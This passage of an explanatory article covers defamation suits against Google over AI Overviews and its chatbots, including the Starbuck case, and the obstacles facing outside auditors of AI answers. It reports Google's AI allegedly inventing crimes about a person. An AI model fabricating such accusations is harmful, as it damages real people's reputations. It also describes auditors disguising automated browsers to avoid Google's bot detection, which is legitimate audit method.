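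Wolf River puts its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. Its case against Google was held up for months by a dispute over which court should hear it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, where companies generally prefer to be sued, but filed too late. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

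A second case has gone further, but it concerns Google's chatbots. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that they falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, damages or malice. For that motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to rule on the question that decided the Munich case.

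American plaintiffs also face a harder test. The Munich court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, but in the United States a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It is unclear how that test applies to text that no employee wrote or read. Repeated complaints may be the most promising way to meet it. Starbuck says he had been alerting Google since 2023.

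Google has had more success against publishers. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that a federal judge sided with Google in lawsuits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Those antitrust cases concerned lost traffic, so they have little bearing on who is liable for a false answer.

### Why outside audits are hard

In his complaint, Starbuck claims that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users. That figure came from Google's AI, which he accuses of inventing facts. He had no better figure because only Google has the records.

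Auditors face the same problem and have to collect answers one search at a time. Google tries to block automated searches, so Xu and colleagues made their software look like a person by removing the signal that identifies an automated browser and typing each query letter by letter, with random pauses. When Google displayed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop software, they put the query back in the queue and tried again with a fresh browser, up to 20 times, rather than trying to get past the test.

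Google also keeps changing the code of its results page, so the software could not rely on an overview being in a fixed place. It looked instead for the small icon beside the words "AI Overview". If Google redesigned the icon, the software could miss overviews, and a careless auditor might conclude that they had become rarer.

When no overview appears, outsiders can't tell whether Google blocked the topic, had low confidence in the answer or judged the ordinary results good enough. The reason matters for judging whether Google treats political subjects evenly. The answers also vary when the same search is repeated, so auditors have to run each search several times to separate a change of policy from chance.

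Access to Google's records would solve much of this. If auditors could see the sub-queries and the passages the model received, they could tell whether an error came from retrieval or from writing. A log of withheld answers, with reasons, would show whether the rules for withholding them are consistent. Display counts would show how many times each known error appeared.

The most valuable data would be a random sample of overviews, drawn in proportion to how often people see them. If experts checked 2,000 of these and found 9% wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The experts could also check the top ordinary results for the same searches, which would help show whether overviews mislead more people than the links they displace.

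Privacy is the main obstacle, since real queries can contain names, addresses and medical details. Google could protect users by leaving out rare queries, but these often have few good sources, so the sample would probably miss some of the worst answers.
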